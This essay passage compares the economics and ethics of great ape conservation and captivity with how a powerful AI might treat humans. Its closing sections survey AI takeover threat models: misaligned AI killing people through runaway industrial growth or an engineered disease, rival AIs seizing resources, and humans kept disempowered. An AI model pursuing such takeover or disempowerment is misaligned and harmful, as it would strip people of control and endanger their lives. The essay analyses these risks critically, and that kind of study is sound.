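Orangutans declined despite that spending, so the amount needed must be higher. By a crude estimate, raising spending per square kilometre in Kalimantan to Sabah's level would cost about $200 million a year, or between two and three parts in a million of world output in the late 2010s. By another, Virunga-style protection of western lowland gorillas would need roughly 200,000 staff, who would cost $1 billion a year at an assumed $5,000 each, around one part in 100,000 of world output today. Neither level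 of spending would guarantee success, since Sabah's orangutans declined too, but humanity could easily afford both.

The income people give up by leaving forest standing is much larger. The spending figures from Santika and colleagues imply about 36 million hectares of orangutan habitat. If oil palm earned $500 per hectare a year after costs, leaving all of that land uncleared would mean giving up $18 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output in 2019. The actual loss is probably far lower, because much of the land is too steep or wet for oil palm, some of it is already legally protected, and producing that much more palm oil would push down the price.

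Even 0.02% is a small share for the world, but a forest's owner is choosing between $500 a hectare and whatever conservation brings in. In Kalimantan, conservationists spent an average of 85 cents per hectare a year, and most of that presumably went on salaries and equipment rather than to landowners. Land prices also affect conservation groups. Habitat protection cost $734 per square kilometre in Sumatra and $252 in Kalimantan, a difference that Santika and colleagues attribute largely to the higher value of Sumatran land for farming.

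### The landholder's choice

A simple model shows how forest can disappear even when the world would rather keep it. Let *G* be what a landholder gains by clearing a forest, *V* the value that everyone in the world together places on keeping it and its apes, and *s* the share of *V* that reaches the landholder as wages, tourist income, payments or personal satisfaction. A landholder who thinks only about these gains will clear the forest when:

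*G* > *sV*

The world as a whole loses from the clearing when *V* is larger than *G*. So the wasteful cases are those where *G* is between *sV* and *V*, and there are more of them when *s* is smaller.

At the average density, a forest of 1,000 hectares in Kalimantan holds five or six orangutans. Clearing it for oil palm would earn $500,000 a year for 25 years, which is worth about $5 million today because later income counts for less. If a billion people would each give two cents, once, to keep the forest, *V* is $20 million. If a tenth of that reaches the landholder, keeping the forest is worth $2 million to the landholder, compared with $5 million for clearing it. The landholder therefore clears it, and a forest worth $20 million to the world is lost for a gain of $5 million.

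The landholder would keep the forest if *s* were above *G* ÷ *V*, which here is 25%. A payment of slightly over $3 million would be enough. Split among the billion people who care, that is about a third of a cent each, for something each person values at two cents.

This example is weak because the two cents is for only one block. The orangutans' range contains about 36,000 blocks of this size, so giving two cents for each would cost a person $720. Many people who sincerely want orangutans to survive would refuse to pay that. To outbid oil palm on every hectare, a billion people would have to give $18 a year each, and it isn't obvious that they would. On the most profitable land, then, apes may be losing partly because people don't value them enough. But hunting probably removed more of Borneo's orangutans than clearing did, and guards cost far less than land, so even people who care only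 a little should be willing to pay for them.

### Why so little of the value reaches the people who decide

Most of the benefits of keeping apes go to people who live far away. Someone in Berlin can enjoy knowing that orangutans exist, while a farmer in Kalimantan loses fruit to them and may lose the right to clear more land. A standing forest protects local people from floods and soil erosion, but each landholder gets only part of that benefit. Conservation spending can add to local resentment. Meijaard told Mongabay that local people grow alienated when they see large sums go to rehabilitating orangutans and none to them.

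A project in Liberia did bring more of the value to local people. For nearly a decade, the Society for the Conservation of Nature of Liberia employed up to 80 villagers as "eco-guards" to look for illegal hunting and mining in forests where western chimpanzees live. Some used their wages to pay for their children's schooling or to buy land and build a house. The money stopped in 2025, which in the model means that *s* fell back to almost nothing. bioGraphic's *The Future of Conservation Without U.S. Aid* reports that one guard then told the society's staff that she and her colleagues would have to go back to what they used to do, which in her case was illegal hunting.

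Distant people could still pay to keep the forest, but each gets the same benefit whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to free ride. A large donor may pay anyway. In the example above, a country with a fifth of the people who care would value the forest at $4 million, so it would gain even by paying the missing $3 million alone, but it would gain more if another country paid. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2025) took roughly this position in its 2026 budget, which proposed to "transfer funding responsibility for international species conservation work back to other countries" and keep the money for American species.

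Officials and companies often gain from clearing forest. An official deciding on a plantation licence hears from a company that stands to make millions, and from almost none of the billion people who would each lose two cents. The American aid agency USAID paid for years of meetings in which local farmers and palm oil companies helped map the areas most worth protecting around the Leuser Ecosystem, a large forest in Sumatra where orangutans live. Husna, a local activist, expects the companies to dominate land-use planning again now that the agency has gone. This is an opponent's prediction, but the companies have a clear incentive to do so.

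War makes it hard to pay anyone to protect a forest. A promise of money next year is worth little to a miner or fighter who may have moved on by then, and a government that doesn't control an area can't enforce its laws there. Outside help can reduce the damage. In the late 1990s, when Rwandan and Ugandan forces occupied the eastern Congo, Diane Russell, an anthropologist at USAID, persuaded Congolese officials to keep letting foreign money reach protected areas in the war zone. Grauer's gorillas still suffered heavy losses there.

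Protection can succeed nearly all the time and still fail in the long run, because each of these problems comes back every year and an owner has to decide to clear a forest only once. If a forest has a 2% chance of being lost in any year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years.

### Money spent on actions nobody has tested

Conservationists also know little about what works. Junker, Petrovan and colleagues (2020), in *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates*, reviewed about 13,000 primate studies published between 1971 and 2015. Only 80 tested whether a conservation action was effective. Experts had listed 162 actions to protect primates, of which researchers had tested 66. A panel of specialists judged the evidence too weak to tell whether 52 of those 66 (79%) worked. The equivalent share for amphibians was 24%.

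Actions rated "unknown" may still work. Apes breed slowly and are hard to count, so a proper test can take many years. Conservationists who see a collapsing population also usually try several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what each one did. The panel rated patrols, regular snare removal, habitat protection and permanent research stations as likely to help. It rated none of the 66 actions as ineffective or harmful, which is hard to believe. Junker and colleagues note that journals are less willing to publish failures, so conservationists may keep repeating each other's mistakes.

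Donors don't always fund the actions with the best evidence. Experts on western chimpanzees reported in a survey that donors clearly preferred projects combining conservation with local development to projects that strengthened law enforcement, although there was little evidence that the development projects worked. This preference may be reasonable, because development projects could raise local people's share of the benefits, but nobody can know whether they do without testing them.

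Orangutan rescue also appeals to Western donors and raises a lot of money, but it does little for wild populations. Julie Sherman, a co-author of the orangutan spending study, says in the University of Kent's *One billion dollars insufficient to halt orangutan decline* (2022) that protecting wild orangutans is much more cost-effective than trying to restore their numbers later. Charities reply that rescue donors want to help individual animals and might not pay for patrols.

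Better spending choices would help, but they can't solve the whole problem. In Kalimantan, rescue and rehabilitation took 18% of spending and habitat protection 31%. Moving all the rescue money to habitat protection would increase habitat spending by a little over half. That would be worthwhile, but the increase is small compared with the gap between 85 cents and $500 a hectare. The value of education campaigns is also unsettled. Santika and colleagues estimated that outreach had the best return of any activity in Sabah, whereas the panel of specialists found the evidence on education inconclusive.

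### The American aid cuts of 2025

President Donald Trump froze American foreign aid on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. By March his administration had ended more than 80% of USAID's programmes, and it closed the agency on 1 July. USAID was best known for food and health aid, and researchers have estimated that the cuts had led to 834,000 human deaths by early 2026. The agency was also one of the world's largest funders of conservation, spending about $366 million on biodiversity in the 2024 fiscal year (Mukpo, 2026, *New report reveals the environmental cost of USAID’s destruction*). That is about $3 for every $1 million of world output, and only some of it went to places with apes.

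The cuts affected all four kinds of great ape:

- **Gorillas.** USAID had helped to monitor mountain gorillas in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and protect their habitat. About a third of the world's mountain gorillas live there, according to Mongabay's *USAID funding freeze throws international conservation into disarray* (2025).
- **Chimpanzees.** USAID withdrew from a project in western Tanzania run by the Jane Goodall Institute, to which it had pledged $29.5 million over five years, as John (2025) reported in *Jane Goodall chimpanzee conservation project in Tanzania hit by USAID cuts*. The Liberian eco-guards lost their main funder.
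- **Bonobos.** The administration ended USAID's forest programme in the Congo Basin, which began in 1995. Since 2006 it had put more than $20 million into the landscape around Salonga National Park, a bonobo stronghold, according to BORGEN's *USAID Programs in the Central Africa Region* (2026).
- **Orangutans.** In Leuser, the Leuser Conservation Forum had to reduce its patrols because another American agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, had been paying for most of them.

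Other money replaced only part of the lost funding. The Leuser group kept patrols going with money meant for a new field station. In August 2025 the Rainforest Trust, an American charity, gave the Liberian society enough money to restart patrols for a time. Some existing donors to other groups gave more, which is the opposite of what free riding would predict. bioGraphic reports that European governments may also cut conservation aid as they spend more on defence. In October 2026, Mongabay's *100 conservation projects are looking for funding after USAID’s closure* (2026) described a list of 100 former USAID projects that still needed new funders.

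Nobody has yet measured how the cuts have affected ape numbers. The most thorough review of the cuts, by two former USAID officials, drew on 150 people in Bangladesh, Peru, Kenya, Colombia and Vietnam, none of which has wild great apes. Any effect would also be hard to detect so soon. If weaker patrols let hunters kill an extra 2% of a population each year, the population would be only about 4% smaller after two years, and a nest survey could easily miss that. In *We will not know what we lost* (DiGirolamo, 2026), Michelle Nijhuis, the journalist who wrote bioGraphic's account, said that some of the damage would take a long time to appear and some would never be known.

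The decision was about foreign aid in general, and apes were a very small part of it, so it could happen without Americans caring any less about apes. Congress had supported conservation abroad for decades under both parties and continued to do so. For 2026 the administration requested no money for the Multinational Species Conservation Fund, which pays for work on great apes, elephants, rhinos, tigers and turtles, but Congress gave it $21 million. The administration requested zero again for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2026).

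But a vote in Congress doesn't by itself pay for guards in the forest. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) invited applications for African ape grants in December 2024, weeks before the administration halted its international grants. By April 2026 the agency had not invited any more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), both houses of Congress passed stopgap bills over the summer to hold spending at 2026 levels into early December, so the fund's longer-term future remained undecided.

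### Many decision-makers or one

Many people who each have a weak preference for keeping apes alive can still fail to protect them, because nobody pools the small amount each would pay and the forest belongs to someone else. The decline of apes is therefore poor evidence that humanity would choose to let them die out if it could decide as a single body.

A single owner of all the world's forests would bear the whole loss from clearing, so *s* would be 1, and the forest in the example would stand as long as the owner valued it at more than $5 million. The owner would have no other donors to wait for and no companies lobbying for a licence. The owner could also end hunting everywhere at once, instead of relying on restraint by thousands of villages that each kill an orangutan now and then.

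However, coordination doesn't make anyone care more. A single owner who valued the forest at $4 million would clear it and every similar forest. When many people decide, apes can survive where someone happens to protect them, as in Bossou, where villagers regard the chimpanzees as sacred. After the American cuts, the Rainforest Trust could pay the Liberian guards because it made its own decisions, but nobody else could step in if a single owner lost interest.

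How far the ape case applies to AI depends partly on how many AIs there are and how well they cooperate. If one AI controlled the world's resources and cared slightly about people, it could act on that concern directly, whereas donors who want to protect apes depend on the people who own the land. It might spare people simply because doing so would use few of its resources. The ape record is more worrying if many AIs compete. Each might prefer that humans survive but still take the land and electricity that people need, because holding back would put it behind its rivals and save few people by itself. AIs might be better than governments at making agreements and checking that others keep them, which would make them act more like a single owner.

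## Kept alive without control: zoos, sanctuaries and reserves

An owner who keeps apes alive must also decide how they will live. Zoos, sanctuaries and reserves each leave different choices to the animals.

Zoos keep apes for display and breeding. Sanctuaries house apes from laboratories, circuses or the pet trade, usually for the rest of their lives. Rehabilitation centres, most of them for orangutans, raise confiscated orphans, teach them to find food and build nests, and release them into a forest. In managed reserves, such as the mountain gorillas' parks, apes live wild inside boundaries that people guard.

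| Who decides on | Zoo | Sanctuary | Release after rehabilitation | Managed reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Staff | Staff | Staff choose the forest, then the ape | The ape, inside the boundary |
| Breeding | Breeding programme | Staff, who usually prevent it | The ape | The ape |
| Company | Staff | Staff | Staff, then the ape | The ape |
| Medical care | Vets, routinely | Vets, routinely | Vets until release, seldom afterwards | Vets, in emergencies if at all |
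| Death | Vets may end a sick ape's life | Vets may end a sick ape's life | Mostly nobody | Mostly nobody |
| Rough number of apes | 1,000 gorillas worldwide | Over 1,000 chimpanzees in Africa | Hundreds of orangutans since 2000 | 1,063 mountain gorillas |

The numbers cover different species because nobody publishes a single count for all captive apes. Writing about "the ape" also overlooks differences between individuals, since a dominant male gorilla has far more choice than a young rival.

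Zoos control breeding especially tightly. In North America and Europe they pool their apes into regional programmes. A coordinator keeps a studbook, a family tree of every animal, and recommends pairings that preserve genetic diversity. Females without a recommendation usually get contraceptives, often the same pills that women take. Zoos have more male gorillas than they can place in breeding groups, because about half of all infants are male but a typical group has only one adult male. They keep many of the spare males in all-male groups, and some European zoos have castrated young ones.

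Zoo populations are of little use as a backup for the rarest apes. Nearly all zoo gorillas are western lowland gorillas, the most numerous kind in the wild. The only Tapanuli orangutan in a zoo is a male in Indonesia, according to allAfrica's *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives, but Many Are Endangered*.

### How captive apes fare

The evidence is mixed on whether captive apes, with regular food and veterinary care, outlive wild ones. Havercamp and colleagues (2019) found a life expectancy at birth of about 28 years in the records of captive chimpanzees in Japan since 1921. For the wild chimpanzees of Ngogo, Wood and colleagues (2017) put it at about 33 years, using records that stop just before an outbreak that killed 25 of them. But Ngogo's forest is unusually rich, and an older estimate from several wild communities was below 15 years. The Japanese average also includes early decades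 when care was poor. A chimpanzee in a modern zoo therefore probably lives longer than most wild ones, but not clearly longer than one in good forest that people leave alone. Orangutans have even less to gain from captivity, since nearly all wild females already survive to breeding age.

Captivity also brings diseases of its own. According to a widely cited estimate from the 1990s, heart disease caused 41% of deaths among captive adult gorillas, and around 70% among males over 30. For decades zoos, meaning no harm, fed gorillas processed biscuits high in starch and sugar, whereas wild gorillas eat mostly leaves, stems and fruit. When Cleveland's zoo switched its two males to leafy plants, each lost about 30 kilograms. Researchers still don't know how much of the heart disease comes from diet.

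Behaviour gives some idea of how captive apes cope mentally. For *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?* (2011), Birkett and Newton-Fisher watched each of 40 chimpanzees in six accredited British and American zoos for 30 hours, looking for 37 behaviours that are absent or rare in the wild, such as rocking, hitting oneself and pulling out hair. Every chimpanzee showed at least two of them. The median animal spent 4.4% of its time on them, or about half an hour of a 12-hour day, but one spent 62%. Newton-Fisher had seen none of the 37 in over 1,000 hours with wild chimpanzees in Uganda.

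"Abnormal" doesn't always mean that an animal is suffering. The most common of these behaviours was eating faeces, which 83% of the chimpanzees did. Researchers have also recorded it in at least six wild populations, and chimpanzees may learn it from each other. Hair-pulling, seen in 58% of the animals, and rocking, seen in 53%, are harder to explain away.

Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith (2016), in *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees*, tested whether the problem was really that widespread by surveying staff at 26 accredited American zoos, which are among the better zoos in the world. The staff reported abnormal behaviour in 64% of their chimpanzees, or 48% if eating faeces is excluded. The true share is probably higher, because keepers have other work to do and will miss behaviour that a dedicated observer would notice.

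Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no link between abnormal behaviour and a chimpanzee's past, but 40 animals are too few to rule one out. *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* describes ten chimpanzees in a Spanish sanctuary, all former pets or performers. They spent only 1.7% of their time on abnormal behaviour. Three of them accounted for 81% of it, and all three had lived in isolation until they were rescued as adults. The sample is tiny and the observers used a different method, so the 1.7% doesn't show that sanctuaries are better than zoos. The study does suggest that years without company can do damage that good care doesn't later undo.

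### Moving apes for their own good

Releasing an ape into the wild gives it back most of the choices in the table, and it can work. Between 1996 and 2001, a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo released 37 orphaned chimpanzees into a national park. When Goossens and colleagues reported on them in 2005, 23 were still in the area, five had died and nine had disappeared. Wild chimpanzees attacked several of the released males, and some would have died without veterinary care.

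Much less is known about orangutans, which are hard to follow and can't easily wear radio collars. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* describes their survival after release as poorly known, and published survival estimates for rehabilitated animals range from about 20% to 80%.

*Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks* (Sherman, Voigt and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of what happens when rescuers move wild orangutans. It covers at least 988 recorded captures in Indonesia between 2005 and 2022. Where the records mentioned health, 82% of the animals were healthy. Of the 743 captures with a known reason, 69% took place because an orangutan was in or near crops, and about half of those animals were only near them. Attacks or harassment by people and forest fires each accounted for 2%.

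Sherman and colleagues mapped 104 capture sites and found that recent forest loss didn't make a capture more likely. Most of these orangutans could have walked to larger forest or stayed where they were, though rescuers often say that the animals have nowhere left to live. About a fifth of the rescuers the researchers consulted said that the authorities required them to move orangutans before trying anything else.

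Moving an orangutan can harm or kill it. In one set of 166 records, 19 animals died during or soon after capture. Among the 268 orangutans whose later history Sherman and colleagues could trace, only 23% went straight to another forest, and a third spent between six months and four years in captivity first. In principle, females should suffer most from a move, because they spend their lives near where they were born and are hostile to strangers. Many orangutans go back. In one year, 31% of recorded translocations involved an animal that people had moved before, and rescuers caught one Sumatran female at least five times.

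Hardly anyone monitors orangutans after releasing them. Sherman and colleagues could find survival data for only 21 released orangutans, 14 of which were seen again during ten months of surveys. Nobody recorded how long after release these sightings occurred.

The effect on whole species is harder to establish. Sherman and colleagues estimate that killing and translocation together remove 11.6% of Sumatra's orangutans each year. This is almost certainly too high, because it would shrink the population by about 10% a year, and surveys by Hadi and colleagues found a decline of 1.8% a year. Nearly all of the 11.6% comes from guesses about unrecorded killing, while reported translocations remove about 0.1% of the population each year.

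Locally, though, translocation can empty a forest of its orangutans. Rescuers took 106 orangutans from one village's land in Kalimantan, nearly all of them within four years, because they feared fire and further clearing. They were partly right, since the area lost 43% of its forest in the year after they removed 76 of the animals. This case is the best defence of translocation in the records, but it is unusual, because most capture sites had lost little forest in the year before the capture.

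### Laboratories and courts

Conditions for captive apes have improved since the 1990s, each time because people argued on the apes' behalf. In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer founded the Great Ape Project, which called for great apes to have rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. A Spanish parliamentary committee endorsed its aims in 2008, but this had no legal effect. A 2023 Spanish animal welfare law gave the government three months to present a bill on great apes, but by mid-2024 the government had only asked the public for opinions.

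The largest practical change was in American laboratories, where scientists had infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV. In 2011 an expert committee concluded that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that owned or supported many of the animals, decided in 2013 to retire most of them and keep 50 in reserve. In 2015 the government extended endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees, so anyone planning a harmful experiment needed a permit. NIH knew of nobody who had applied for one, and that November it decided to retire the last 50 too.

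Retiring the chimpanzees took much longer than deciding to do so. Officials judged many of them too ill to travel to Chimp Haven, the federal sanctuary in Louisiana. Michigan Public (2022) describes nine that were probably healthy enough to travel but had to stay because each was closely bonded to a sicker companion. At a facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, a panel of vets advised against moving any of the remaining 44, and NIH said they would live out their lives there. NIH reversed that decision after the contractor warned that many of the staff would retire by July 2025.

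In November 2026 NIH announced that its last chimpanzees, at a centre in Texas, would start moving to Chimp Haven in early 2027, according to Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026). Prada's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (2026) reports that there are 33 of them.

Lawyers have tried to free apes through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention, with their clearest successes in Argentina. In 2015 a judge in Buenos Aires ruled that Sandra, an orangutan in the city's zoo, had legal rights. The following year a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone since her companions died. Cecilia went to a sanctuary in Brazil in 2017 and Sandra to one in Florida in 2019. The rulings got them better keepers and more company, but staff still decide where they go and what they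 eat. Apes that grew up in zoos would probably not survive in a forest.

American courts have refused to free captive chimpanzees. Eugene Fahey, then a judge on New York's highest court, voted in 2018 against hearing the cases of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, but wrote that a chimpanzee is plainly not just a thing. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees in a zoo in the north of the state (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). One justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have taken the case because of the scientific evidence about chimpanzees' minds (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*).

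The latest rulings concern elephants, but the reasoning would apply to apes too. In October 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026). Its reason was that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ", meaning that property can't use habeas corpus. The court relied partly on a state law that counts corporations and partnerships as persons but does not mention animals. Four days later, *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) supported a petition for two elephants at the Honolulu zoo. Hawaii's Supreme Court was still considering that case in November (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*).

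### Futures in which AI keeps people

The physicist Max Tegmark described human versions of these arrangements in the 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The "benevolent dictator" scenario is much closer to a reserve with excellent veterinary care than to a zoo. An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people are glad it does. The AI has ended poverty and disease, and people can choose between regions devoted to learning, art, religion or pleasure, but they can't replace the AI or build a rival.

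Some writers on AI risk think the most likely outcome is a comfortable life without power, which they call permanent disempowerment. They reason that an AI with even a slight concern for people could look after them using very little of its resources, but would have no reason to treat their interests as equal to its own. They may put the chance of extinction at around 20% and give most of the remaining probability to disempowerment. Those numbers are guesses, and whether an AI would have even a slight concern for people is a separate question.

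People might also give up control voluntarily. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people ever should (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

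Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

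Amodei responded the day Mills's report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that Castro quotes, he wrote that AI should be accountable to democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

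Most of those remarks are consistent with the denial. Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A 2024 essay of his is harder to reconcile with the denial, because it describes one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although Amodei said that the AIs' judgement could come from human values.

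The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could hand over one task after another, each for a good reason, and be left with only a formal right to overrule decisions they could no longer follow. Amodei, who shares part of this worry, wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors, because AI's abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control.

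### Whether such a life would be good

The case for such a life begins with history. Most people have never had much say in how their societies were run. Medieval peasants had no vote, yet many of their lives were surely worth living. Someone under a benevolent AI could be far healthier and freer in their personal life than anyone today, with no need to work and a free choice of friends, partners and places to live. The ape evidence partly supports this view. Zoo chimpanzees lack control over nearly everything in the table, while a mountain gorilla chooses its own food and company and doesn't know that a park authority exists. If captive apes suffer from confinement, boredom and loneliness, an AI could spare people all three and still make every important decision about the future itself.

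People would know that an AI was in charge, though, and many would mind. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, offers a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences, and many people say they would refuse it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Someone who thinks this way could enjoy every day under a benevolent AI and still regard humanity's loss of self-government as a tragedy.

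Others think the main loss is everything that humanity might have done. AI Impacts summarises the second species argument as concluding that the future would lose most of its value because humans would not control it. On this view, a pleasant life on Earth would do little to make up for losing the rest of the universe, unless the AI did something worthwhile with it.

Even people who care only about comfort should worry that keepers make mistakes and change their plans, and that those they keep can't dismiss them. Zoos fed gorillas the wrong food for decades. NIH promised 44 chimpanzees a home for life and then had to move the survivors. Peasants had some power over their kings, who needed their labour and taxes and sometimes faced revolts. An AI that ran its own factories would need nothing from people, so they would have no way to make it keep its promises.

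Contentment would also be weak evidence that things were going well. Elon Musk has said for years that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, as Mills notes. Labradors are happy with their owners partly because people chose which dogs could breed. An AI that controlled human reproduction or upbringing could produce people who were content with whatever it gave them. Musk backs technology that would link brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI. Altman similarly called merging with machines "probably our best-case scenario" in a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts quotes.

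The objection about mistakes is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how much anyone values autonomy for its own sake. But it applies much less to limited transfers of power. A city that let an AI run its traffic lights for five years would risk little if people could still run them afterwards.

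## Would a small amount of care from AI keep humans alive?

An AI that keeps people alive, in comfort or otherwise, must have some reason to. That reason might be very weak. Whether it would be enough depends on what the AI would have to give up to keep people alive, and on how a powerful agent treats things it cares about only slightly.

### How an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives three reasons why an AI that cared nothing for humans might kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would then freeze. Finally, people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the AI might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a rival.

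Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that it was more plausible that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If an AI doubled energy use every year, with nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in under 13 years. The surface would then warm by about 50°C. This harm would be incidental, like that done by clearing forest for oil palm, but nobody could escape it by moving elsewhere.

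### A billionth of everything

Christiano mainly argued that an AI could avoid all this by giving up very little. Almost all the matter and energy it might ever use lies outside the solar system. Keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion by perhaps a month, and a few distant galaxies would move out of reach in that time. Christiano estimated that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

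A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things most of them care little about, including respect for gods they don't believe in. In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that humans would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker beings want. Humans kill cows, but only when they gain something that matters to them.

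Humans are the only minds this capable so far, and they turned out slightly kind although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like those of humans, and the more preferences it has, the better the odds that at least one favours people. Developers also train AI on human writing and reward it for behaving kindly. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

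Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), criticizes a cruder version of this argument, that the solar system's size is enough to keep people safe. An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the Sun would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach Earth, giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

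He could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, as Yudkowsky grants, so the example does not refute Christiano's argument. Both think complete indifference from an AI would be fatal to humans. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little, and what it would do if it did.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave numerical estimates for the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The estimates all apply to a scenario in which misaligned AI has already taken over. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI changes them into very different people without their consent.

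The most important steps concern industrial growth. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. That leaves:

chance that a small motive exists and is enough = 85% × 80% = 68%

A small motive to keep humans alive could fail in three ways. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters to it, several AIs might be racing each other, or the AI might simply never get round to saving people. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at looking after tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that take few resources.

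Greenblatt then raises the 68% to about 75%, because some AIs might care a good deal about people and others might not want to grow quickly. In the remaining 25% of takeovers, industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | Another 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead or altered | 4% | Another 4% chance of many deaths |
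| The takeover itself | 5% | Together with the extinction risk, about 25% of people on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people on average, if humanity survives |

The takeover figures apply only if growth hasn't already killed everyone. An AI might release an engineered disease to remove opposition, for example, or it might avoid killing people because it still needed human allies. The overall estimate is then:

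expected share of people killed = 25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 50%

The answer depends almost entirely on the 85%, which covers two very different motives. The AI might care about people itself, or it might spare them because it expects someone else to reward it. That could be aliens it met later, or a civilisation it could never contact, if each side could predict how the other would behave and act as though they had made a deal. This second kind of arrangement is called acausal trade.

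In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough at only about 35%. He gave trade with outside beings, which nobody has ever detected, about a 75% chance of being enough, but only if the AI took such deals seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If 35% replaces 85% in the calculation, the chance that care is enough falls from 68% to 28%, so much of the optimism depends on this trade.

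The same comment raised the estimated chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. A more pessimistic reader of Redwood Research's copy of the notes put the chance of even slight care, from either kind of motive, at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the percentages are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

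### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, objected in 2026 that AI is unlikely to kill a large share of humanity and leave the rest alive. If people saw the oceans starting to boil, they would fight back, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low while they work, and deaths can jump once they fail. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill close to 50% of the people on board.

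Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, and only an 8% chance of anything in between.

This forecast isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's, because Levin's percentages include futures in which no takeover happens. For takeovers alone, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if the 63% consists entirely of futures without a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%. So Levin predicts that nearly everyone dies once an AI has taken over, rather than a split between few deaths and extinction.

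Greenblatt's 50% is an average over outcomes that range from hardly any deaths to no survivors. The main disagreement is over whether an AI that had taken control would spare humans.

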